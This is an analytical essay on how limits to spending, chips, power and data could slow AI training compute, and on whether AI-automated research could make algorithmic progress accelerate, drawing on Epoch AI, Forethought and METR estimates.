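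The leading developers have been increasing their compute faster than the chip supply grows by taking a larger share of it. OpenAI and Anthropic together used perhaps 15% to 20% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. In Epoch AI's illustration, they start at 20% and quadruple their compute every year while the world's total triples. Their share doubles in two and a half years and reaches about 80% within five. Their growth would have to slow to the growth rate of the world's total by around 2030 at the latest.

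Electricity seems to be less of a limit for now. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* puts AI's worldwide power demand in the tens of gigawatts, about as much as New York State uses. *3 Bottlenecks to AI Compute* also reports Patel's view that the United States can add about 20 gigawatts a year and that memory and processors will be the bottleneck by 2030.

A rough calculation supports Patel's view at today's level of spending, but not if spending keeps growing. Epoch AI estimates that a gigawatt of AI data centre capacity costs about $38 billion up front, so 20 gigawatts would cost $760 billion, slightly more than the four companies' budget for 2026. If that budget grew by 70% a year, it would pay for about 55 gigawatts in 2028. Some of that capacity would be outside the United States, and some of the money goes on other things, but power could still become scarce within two years if capital did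 not run short first.

A shortage of data limits training compute indirectly, by lowering the return on pretraining. The forum post *Slowdown After 2028* argues that pretraining will use up the available natural text this decade, and that training compute will grow three to four times more slowly after 2027–2029. Developers could still buy chips and use them for reinforcement learning instead, though it is unclear how far that can replace new text. The date when text runs out therefore shouldn't be treated as the date when compute stops growing.

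### Earlier estimates of the limits

In 2024 Epoch AI estimated how large a training run the supply of power, chips and data would allow by 2030. The estimate did not consider whether developers would choose to invest hundreds of billions of dollars, but they have since shown that they will. It also assumed that one company could gather 10% to 40% of the relevant supply for a run spread over several sites. At the end of 2025 OpenAI had 10% to 15% of the world's AI compute, and it used only part of that for training because it also had to serve users. The estimate is therefore better read as the largest run the supply would permit than as the size of run to expect.

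In 2025, Epoch AI forecast that compute growth would slow because larger data centres take longer to build. xAI built its first Colossus site, with over 100,000 H100s, in 122 days, whereas sites above a gigawatt usually take years. Epoch AI then expected Meta's Hyperion cluster in late 2029 or 2030. It now estimates that Hyperion will have the computing power of 3.7 million H100s by January 2028, more than twice that of today's largest site. It also estimates that a gigawatt site takes about two years to build.

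Growth in the size of the largest sites has not yet slowed. *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, a 2025 study, found that the performance of leading systems had doubled every nine months. According to Epoch AI, the record for a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, rising from 80,000 H100 equivalents to 1.5 million now.

### When spending reaches 1% and 3% of world output

If spending S grows at rate g and world output W at rate w, spending reaches a share s of output after

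n = ln(sW/S) / ln((1 + g)/(1 + w))

years. The IMF's *World Economic Outlook* (2026) puts world output at $126.3 trillion in 2026 and $158.4 trillion in 2031, which implies growth of 4.6% a year in current dollars.

| Spending in 2026 | Growth per year | Years to 1% | Years to 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four largest companies, $730 billion | 70% | 1.1 | 3.4 |
| Four largest companies, $730 billion | 84% | 1.0 | 2.9 |
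| All AI capital spending, about $1 trillion | 70% | 0.5 | 2.7 |
| Anthropic's compute, $40 billion annualised | 300% | 2.6 | 3.4 |

The four companies' capital spending would pass 1% of world output in 2027 and 3% in 2029. Anthropic's compute bill, which has been quadrupling every year, would on its own reach 3% at about the same time. Some of the four companies' spending is unrelated to AI, but excluding a quarter of the total would delay the 1% and 3% dates by only about seven months.

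We don't know whether the limit is 1%, 3% or some other share, but the date of the slowdown barely depends on it. At these growth rates, tripling the share that investors will tolerate delays the slowdown by only 2.3 years, but triples the level of spending at which it begins. We can therefore say with some confidence that spending growth will slow around the end of the decade, unless AI makes the world economy grow much faster, but we have little idea how high spending will be by then.

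A 2023 forecasting model from Epoch AI shows how little anyone knew about the height. It capped spending on a single training run with

I = M(1 − exp(−v/M))

where v is what spending would be without a limit and M is the most that the world would pay. If v grows exponentially, I follows an S-curve with its inflection at 63% of the ceiling, rather than the logistic's 50%. The model needs a value for M, and Epoch AI tentatively put it between 0.0137% and 1.46% of world output, an 80% interval that runs from about $16 billion to $1.7 trillion. With training costs growing 3.5-fold a year, this hundredfold range in height corresponds to less than four years' difference in timing.

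Compute would also keep growing after spending slowed. In Epoch AI's model, M rises with world output, and each dollar buys more compute every year. If spending grew only as fast as the real economy, at about 2.6% a year, and chips kept improving at 49% a year, the compute bought each year would still grow 1.5-fold annually. That is far slower than fivefold a year, but it amounts to about a seventyfold increase in a decade.

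### From less compute to shorter time horizons

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, work out what such a slowdown would do to METR's time horizon. Their model has two equations:

Y = F(AC)

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) E^λ

Y is the time horizon, C is training compute and E is compute for experiments. A is the multiplier from better algorithms, so AC is effective compute. In the second equation, algorithmic progress comes from experiments, and β measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find.

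Dividing the second equation by A shows that algorithms improve at a rate proportional to E^λ/A^β. When E grows steadily, this rate settles at the point where the top and bottom of the fraction grow equally fast, which makes the growth rate of A equal to λ/β times that of E. If training and experimental compute both grow at rate g, then

growth rate of Y = γ(1 + λ/β)g

where γ is the percentage increase in the horizon from 1% more effective compute. Time horizons and compute had both grown at roughly constant rates up to 2025, so γ must have been roughly constant as well. Horizon growth is then proportional to compute growth, and halving one halves the other.

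Two steady exponentials are always proportional in this sense, whether or not one causes the other, so the causal claim depends on the model. Whitfill and colleagues tested part of it on the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, in which models of different sizes share the same algorithms. The logarithm of the horizon rose roughly linearly with the logarithm of compute over about four orders of magnitude, levelling off somewhat at the top. A fit with one shared slope explained 91% of the variation, or 95% after they adjusted for how efficiently each model used its compute. They don't regard two families as decisive evidence.

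Whitfill and colleagues then applied the rule to OpenAI's projections, in which compute growth slows from about 2028. The slowdown delays a one-month horizon at 50% reliability from 2029 to 2033, and at 80% reliability by seven years. More distant milestones are delayed longer because more of the progress toward them takes place after compute growth slows. When they let γ decline as compute grows, as the levelling off suggests it might, the delay to a one-week horizon increases from two years to seven.

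The simple rule depends on leaving researchers out of the second equation. More or better researchers, human or AI, cannot speed up progress in the model without more compute, so the model excludes a loop in which AI improves its own software on a fixed stock of chips. Whitfill and colleagues acknowledge this, and in an appendix they add human researchers and find that halving compute growth would slow the horizon's growth by about 45% instead of 50%. That result uses OpenAI's staff numbers, which grew 1.6-fold a year, but AI labour could grow much faster.

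Later data contradict one of the model's premises. By November 2026 horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months, instead of every seven. For proportionality to explain this with γ and λ/β unchanged, compute would have had to grow nearly twice as fast on a log scale, but OpenAI's growth of about fourfold a year in 2024 and 2025 shows no such change. Reasoning models probably changed the relationship between compute and horizons. A slowdown in compute could still halve the pace of progress, but on the newer trend horizons would then double every seven months, which was the normal pace when Whitfill and colleagues wrote.

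### Limits that prices and governments can move

Investors can slow compute growth well before spending on compute reaches any particular share of world output. Alphabet's shares fell by more than 12% in the first session after its autumn results. Microsoft's shares barely moved, and it was the only one of the four largest spenders with positive free cash flow. International Business Times' *Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle* describes a sharp sell-off in AI shares in November 2026. Lower share prices make raising money by selling shares more expensive, and lenders may also become warier.

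The sell-off has had little time to affect construction. In late October, companies told investors to expect more spending in 2027, but that was before the November falls, so it is weak evidence of how they will respond. Contracts are a better reason to expect little change at first. Al Bayan's *شركات كبرى تتعهد بـ 3 تريليونات دولار للذكاء الاصطناعي* reports that five companies have committed to about $1.3 trillion of future leases and $1.9 trillion of other purchases, some of them spread over decades. If investors stayed away, the effect on compute would probably show from 2028 onwards. Lower spending could also slow progress, which could put off more investors, as happened in the search for antibiotics.

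Governments can limit compute for some developers without limiting the world's total. A US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. Earlier controls had stopped Chinese companies from buying these chips but not from renting them abroad. The Business Times reports that the Chinese developer Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it can no longer rent them at all. Because chips are scarce, other customers would probably take the capacity. A curve fitted to Chinese training runs might then flatten while world compute kept rising. Growth in Chinese training compute could resume if US policy changed or China made more chips.

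A limit of this kind should not be used as the ceiling, K, of a logistic curve. In a logistic curve, the slowdown depends only on how close the quantity is to K, whereas the slowdown from these limits depends on interest rates, licences and what AI companies earn. Scarcity also raises prices and profits, which gives suppliers a reason to add capacity. Prices for renting AI chips rose by about 30% in early 2026, and Samsung's profit margin reached a record 72%.

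Over a short enough period, though, forecasters can treat a movable limit as fixed. A gigawatt site takes about two years to build, so the sites already under construction largely determine how much compute developers can have in 2028, even if prices or government policies change in the meantime. Adding up those sites gives a reasonable upper bound for that year. The same sum would not be a reliable bound for 2032, because it would leave out data centres whose construction has not started yet.

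## Algorithmic progress: known limits, research effort and feedback

If growth in training compute slows around the end of the decade, better algorithms could still keep AI improving. Algorithmic progress has no supply limit as visible as a budget or a shortage of memory chips. But it requires researchers and experiments, and AI now does a growing share of the research.

### Comparing the compute that one result needs

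Researchers usually measure algorithmic progress by fixing a result, such as a score on a test, and comparing how much compute it takes to reach at two dates:

A = compute needed with the old methods / compute needed with the new methods

OpenAI found that training an image-recognition system to the same level of performance took 44 times less compute in 2019 than in 2012, so efficiency doubled about every 16 months.

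Effective compute is training compute multiplied by A. A run of 10^26 operations, with methods three times as efficient as those of the reference date, has an effective compute of 3 × 10^26. Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, estimate that effective compute has recently grown about tenfold a year. They attribute half of AI progress to compute and half to software, which implies that each grew roughly 3.2-fold a year. Epoch AI's figures of fivefold a year for compute and threefold for algorithms would imply fifteenfold annual growth in effective compute.

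Eth and Davidson collect estimates from several fields in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Forethought, 2025). The last column of the table converts each doubling time into a yearly gain.

| What was measured | Doubling time | Gain per year |
|---|---|---|
| Image recognition, training (OpenAI) | 16 months | 1.7-fold |
| Image recognition, training (Epoch AI) | 9 months | 2.5-fold |
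| Language models, training (Epoch AI) | 8 months | 2.8-fold |
| Translation, training (OpenAI, two analyses) | 4 and 6 months | 8-fold and 4-fold |
| The board game Go, training (OpenAI) | 4 months | 8-fold |
| The video game Dota, training (OpenAI) | 25 days | 25,000-fold |
| Language models, cost of running | 3.6 months | 10-fold |

The Dota figure shows how much the baseline matters. OpenAI's estimates for games and translation were rougher than its image recognition estimate and covered shorter periods. The first system to do something new probably uses compute inefficiently, so anyone who measures progress from that system will find a very fast rate of improvement that can't last.

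The estimate for training language models covers 2012 to 2023 and has a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 14 months, equivalent to a yearly gain of 1.8-fold to 5.3-fold. It probably understates the pace of progress because it leaves out improvements made after the main training run, such as fine-tuning, better prompts and supporting software. One such technique often improves performance in a particular area by more than a fivefold increase in training compute would. The cost figure probably overstates the pace because it includes cheaper hardware and thinner profit margins. Eth and Davidson settle on a doubling time of about six months for both training and running models.

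A ratio of this kind also can't measure new abilities. To say how much more efficient today's methods are at writing software, we would need to know how much compute 2012 methods would have needed to do it, and perhaps no practical amount would have been enough.

### Gains that grow with scale

OpenAI's and Epoch AI's estimates of algorithmic progress in image recognition differ partly because some improvements increase efficiency much more on a large problem than on a small one. For example, a simple way of sorting n items takes about n² steps, and a better one takes about n × log2(n). The better method is about 100 times as efficient for a thousand items and about 50,000 times as efficient for a million, so no single figure describes the gain.

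Training methods could behave the same way. Suppose a new method needs compute proportional to C^0.8 to match what the old method achieves with compute C. The efficiency gain is then proportional to C^0.2, so it rises 2.5-fold whenever developers scale up by a factor of 100. If compute grows fivefold a year, the gain measured on the largest models rises by 38% a year even if nobody develops a better method. Testing the same two methods on a small, old task would not reveal that growth.

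Eth and Davidson raise a related possibility, that researchers have been finding easy improvements at each new scale because nobody had designed algorithms for it before. They leave open whether major advances such as the transformer, the design behind today's language models, depended on growing hardware. Davidson and Houlden try to estimate the effect by comparing OpenAI's 16 months with Epoch AI's 9. OpenAI measured progress at a fixed level of performance, which largely removes the benefit of growing scale, so they treat the gap as a measure of that benefit. This implies that a little under half of the progress depended on scale, but the estimate is rough because the two studies covered different years and used different methods.

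If much of the gain from better algorithms depends on scale, multiplying compute by a single efficiency figure is misleading. Slower growth in compute would then also slow measured algorithmic progress, even if researchers were as productive as ever.

### An algorithm that reached its limit

For some problems, mathematicians can prove a limit on how fast any algorithm can be. One such problem is finding a minimum spanning tree, the set of links with the shortest total length that connects every point in a network, such as cables joining a group of towns. Any algorithm that finds one has to look at every possible link, because a link it skipped might have been short enough to belong in the tree. Its running time must therefore grow at least as fast as the number of possible links.

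*A Deterministic Linear Time Algorithm for Minimum Spanning Tree* (Khanna, Putterman and Song, November 2026) reached that bound with an algorithm whose running time grows in direct proportion to the size of the network. *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (Aaronson, 2026) explains that an algorithm using random choices already ran this fast, but the best one without them was slower by a factor called the inverse Ackermann function. This factor stays below 5 for any network a computer could store. Closing the gap had nonetheless been a major open problem for decades. The researchers wrote that the main ideas were "entirely generated by AI"; the model was OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra.

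More research can't overcome this limit, which is about as firm as any in technology. But the limit applies only to how running time grows with the size of the network. Programmers can still make each step faster, and better chips can speed up all of them. The new algorithm might not beat older ones in practice, because the factor it removes was already small.

A proven limit can also be too loose to help a forecaster. Aaronson describes proofs by Anthropic and OpenAI, also from November 2026, about the permanent, a quantity computed from a square grid of numbers. They show that the number of arithmetic operations needed grows faster than any fixed power of the grid's width n. The best known method takes about 2^n steps, far more than the proven minimum, so there might be room for enormous improvement or none at all.

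Sherry and Thompson surveyed many families of algorithms, each of which solves one kind of problem. According to Eth and Davidson, close to half of the families had barely improved over several decades when applied to very large datasets. About a quarter had doubled in efficiency every one to three years, and another quarter had doubled in less than a year. The median improvement was 28% a year. Some of the families that barely improved may have been at a provable limit, while in others nobody had found anything better. Progress looks flat in both cases, as it did for antibiotics, and only a proof can distinguish them.

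### How far training might be from its limit

No one has proved a tight limit on how efficiently a computer could learn. Davidson and Houlden estimate how far an AI that can fully automate AI research would be from what they call effective limits. They assume that training this AI takes about 10^28 operations. A human brain performs perhaps 10^15 operations a second, or about 10^24 over thirty years of learning, so human learning would be 10,000 times as efficient. To allow for uncertainty, they widen this estimate to a range of 100 to 1 million times (2 to 6 orders of magnitude).

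They then estimate how much better than human learning a computer could do.

| Source of improvement | Estimated gain |
|---|---|
| Far more data than a person meets in a lifetime | 10 to 100,000-fold |
| More time spent on relevant material | 3 to 10-fold |
| Better-quality material | 3 to 300-fold |
| Freedom from the brain's physical constraints | 3 to 100-fold |
| Changes like those that make some people more able than others | 3 to 10-fold |
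| A better learning algorithm than evolution found | 3 to 30-fold |
| Better coordination between copies | 3 to 10-fold |

Multiplied together, these come to between 4 and 14 orders of magnitude. Davidson and Houlden cut the top of the range to 10 because some gains may be counted twice. They then add the gap between AI and human learning, for a total of 6 to 16 orders of magnitude.

The largest factor in the table rests on an analogy with the brain, which has around 10^14 connections but takes in only about 10^9 pieces of data in thirty years, at one per second. A rule of thumb for language models recommends about 20 pieces of data for each connection. If the brain followed the same rule, it would be badly short of data, but it may well follow a different one. The low end of the range, 6 orders of magnitude, assumes that every source will yield at least a threefold gain. If several yielded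 nothing, the limit could be closer. Davidson and Houlden call this parameter a massive uncertainty and point out that the gains would be much bigger than any on record. The largest example they know of is a hundredfold improvement in the efficiency of training GPT-2 over three years.

Their limit is also on how much more capable a model could become with a fixed amount of training compute, whereas OpenAI measured the reduction in compute needed for a fixed result. The limit on that reduction could be much closer, since at some point there would be too little computation left to learn anything complicated.

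An estimate this wide is of little use as the ceiling, K, of a logistic curve, because the top of the range is ten billion times the bottom. Even with K at the bottom of the range, the logistic's saturation term would initially lower the growth rate by only one part in a million, too little to detect. At the recent pace of software progress, about half an order of magnitude a year, reaching the ceiling would take 12 to 32 years. Well before then, progress depends mainly on research effort.

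### The research equation

The calculation for transistor density and Whitfill and colleagues' model both used versions of an equation from economics, where E is research effort and A is efficiency:

growth rate of A = c × E^a × A^(−b)

The constant c sets the units. The exponent a describes how much the growth rate rises with effort, and it is usually below 1 because people working at the same time duplicate some of each other's work. If a is 0.5, quadrupling the effort doubles the growth rate. If b, which measures how quickly progress gets harder, is 0.25 and effort stays constant, the growth rate halves by the time efficiency has risen 16-fold.

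Suppose that effort stays constant. If the growth rate is g at the start, the solution is

A(t)/A(0) = (1 + bgt)^(1/b)

As with transistors, growth keeps slowing, but efficiency never reaches a ceiling. If efficiency starts by tripling every year and b is 0.25, it rises about 200-fold in ten years, compared with 59,000-fold if it had kept tripling. By then it is growing by 34% a year.

If effort instead grows exponentially at a rate n, the growth rate g changes according to

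dg/dt = g(an − bg)

This is Verhulst's logistic equation, with the growth rate of A in place of a population. The growth rate has an upper limit of an/b, but A has no limit. An exponential trend in efficiency can therefore be a sign that effort is growing exponentially, as it did in chip research.

AI that does AI research adds a feedback loop. More efficient AI means that the same chips can run more, or better, artificial researchers. In the simplest version of this, AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips and E is proportional to A, so the growth rate is proportional to A^(a−b). Progress slows down if a is less than b, stays exponential if they are equal and accelerates if a is greater than b. In the last case, the equation has A becoming infinite after a finite time:

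T = 1/((a − b)g)

Nothing can actually become infinite, so the equation would have to stop holding before then. It can't tell us how long before.

Eth and Davidson illustrate the difference with an AI that writes one research paper a month. Two papers double its efficiency, so the same hardware can then run two copies. If each further doubling takes three times as many papers as the last, the doublings take 2 months, 3 months, 4.5 months and so on. If each takes only 1.5 times as many, they take 2 months, 1.5 months, 1.1 months and so on, and infinitely many doublings would fit into eight months.

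Progress could be very fast for a while even as it slows. Eth and Davidson consider a case in which a/b is 0.7 and the first doubling of efficiency takes a month. Each doubling takes 35% longer than the one before, but efficiency rises about thirtyfold in 300 days.

### Estimates of a/b

The ratio a/b can be estimated from past data. When effort and efficiency both grow steadily, a/b equals the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of effort, so it is roughly the number of times efficiency doubles whenever effort doubles. Epoch AI measured effort by the number of researchers and estimated a/b at 1.4 for computer vision, with a range from 0.8 to 2.4. Eth and Davidson report that Epoch's central estimates for other areas were 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming, 1.6 for how much data game-playing systems need and 3.5 for programs that solve large logic puzzles.

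Most of these estimates are above 1, the level needed for acceleration, but none is for AI researchers working with a fixed stock of chips. Eth and Davidson's best guess for AI software is between 1 and 4, which they reduce to between 0.5 and 2 if hardware stops growing. Davidson and Houlden explain each step of a similar adjustment, starting from the computer vision figure.

| Adjustment | a/b afterwards |
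|---|---|
| Computer vision estimate | 1.4 |
| Efficiency gains also make models more capable | 2.8 |
| Improvements made after the main training run | 4 |
| No growth in compute for experiments | 3 |
| No new scales of hardware to design for | 1.7 |
| Returns get worse by 2030 | 1.2 |

The final figure is only just above 1, and the adjustments that lead to it are much larger than that margin. If better efficiency did not count double for making models more capable, the figure would be 0.6 and progress would slow down. To reflect this uncertainty, Davidson and Houlden use a range of 0.4 to 3.6 and put the chance of acceleration at about 60%.

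They also assume that a/b falls by the same amount every time software doubles, until it reaches zero at the effective limit. This slows growth from the start, more like a Gompertz curve than a logistic. In their median case, progress therefore begins to slow after a few orders of magnitude, long before it nears the limit. Allowing for these uncertainties, they estimate a 60% chance that software alone would produce more than three years of AI progress within one year, and a 20% chance of more than ten years. They warn readers not to trust the exact numbers.

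### Whether researchers would run out of compute

The most serious objection to the feedback loop is that researchers need compute for experiments. The number of researchers and the amount of compute both grew during the years these estimates cover. If compute caused most of the progress, the estimates overstate researchers' contribution, and adding millions of artificial researchers without more chips would achieve little. Whitfill and colleagues' model is an extreme version of this view because it leaves researchers out altogether.

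Eth and Davidson reply that better algorithms also reduce the compute each experiment needs, so a fixed stock of chips can run more experiments every year. Researchers can also extrapolate from small experiments, as OpenAI did when it predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of its compute. Plentiful AI labour could catch bugs before an experiment starts, choose better experiments and stop unpromising ones early. Some kinds of research, such as improving prompts and supporting software, need little compute.

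These are good reasons to expect some progress on fixed hardware, but they don't settle how much. Davidson and Houlden combine labour L and compute C as

research input = L^α × C^(1−α)

With their median α of 0.5, a hundred times as much labour on the same chips gives ten times the research input, and extra labour never stops helping. They call this an important assumption. If each researcher instead needed some minimum amount of compute, extra labour would eventually add nothing. Research effort would then be constant, and progress would follow the slowing curve that constant effort produces, however able the artificial researchers were.

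The direct evidence is mostly expert opinion. Davidson and Houlden cite interviews in which AI researchers guessed that their progress would be 40% slower with a tenth of the compute. The model's median values imply a similar slowdown of 50%. But the scenario reduces compute per researcher far more than the interview question did. It replaces every human researcher with 30 AI systems that each think 30 times as fast, so 900 times as much labour would share the same chips. Researchers might not cope with a cut that large, even if they could cope with the one in the interviews.

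Training time could be a bottleneck too, because each new model takes months to train. Developers could use part of each efficiency gain to shorten training runs. With a 30-fold gain, for example, they could cut the training time to a third and still have a tenfold gain left for a more capable model. When Davidson and Houlden added this to their model, the results barely changed.

### METR's measurements at Anthropic

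AI already does enough research that outsiders can look for an effect on the pace of progress. METR staff worked at Anthropic from August to October 2026, with access to internal data on unreleased models and training compute, and interviewed about fifteen employees. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true multiple were closer to 1.3 or 3.

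The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's combined capability scale, on which scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause this, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. That also counts against scale-dependent efficiency gains as the cause, since they should not speed up while compute grows at its old pace. METR guesses that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration but says this is very uncertain.

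If compute growth did not change, software must account for the whole increase, so software progress must have sped up by more than total progress did. If half of Anthropic's earlier progress came from compute, as Davidson and Houlden assume for AI in general, software must have been contributing 2.8 times as much as before.

The figure of 1.9 is less certain than its confidence interval suggests. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. Including models from all developers gave an estimate of 1.4. METR says this gap may exist because the scores of Anthropic's earlier models were too low, which would exaggerate the acceleration, or because Anthropic's models are less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' are.

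Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR also warns that the scale covers tasks that are easy to check and may overstate the real improvement, and that progress in the comparison period may have been unusually slow. In informal polls, employees said the newest internal model made them around 12 times as productive. METR treated this as very weak evidence, because people answered quickly and faster individuals don't speed up the whole company by the same amount.

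Outsiders can't check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Even for those who saw it, much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but said the details could help other developers go faster.

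Even a well-established doubling would not show that a is greater than b, because in the research equation any large enough increase in effort raises the growth rate, whatever b is. Anthropic's employees still direct the work and use AI mainly as an assistant, so research effort can rise both because AI takes over more of their tasks and because it gets better at them. Growth from taking over tasks ends once AI does all of them. Only after that would it be possible to tell, with a constant stock of chips, whether progress kept accelerating or began to slow. METR saw no sign of a major bottleneck in the next twelve months, but its view of the bottlenecks changed several times during the assessment, and it has little confidence in that conclusion.
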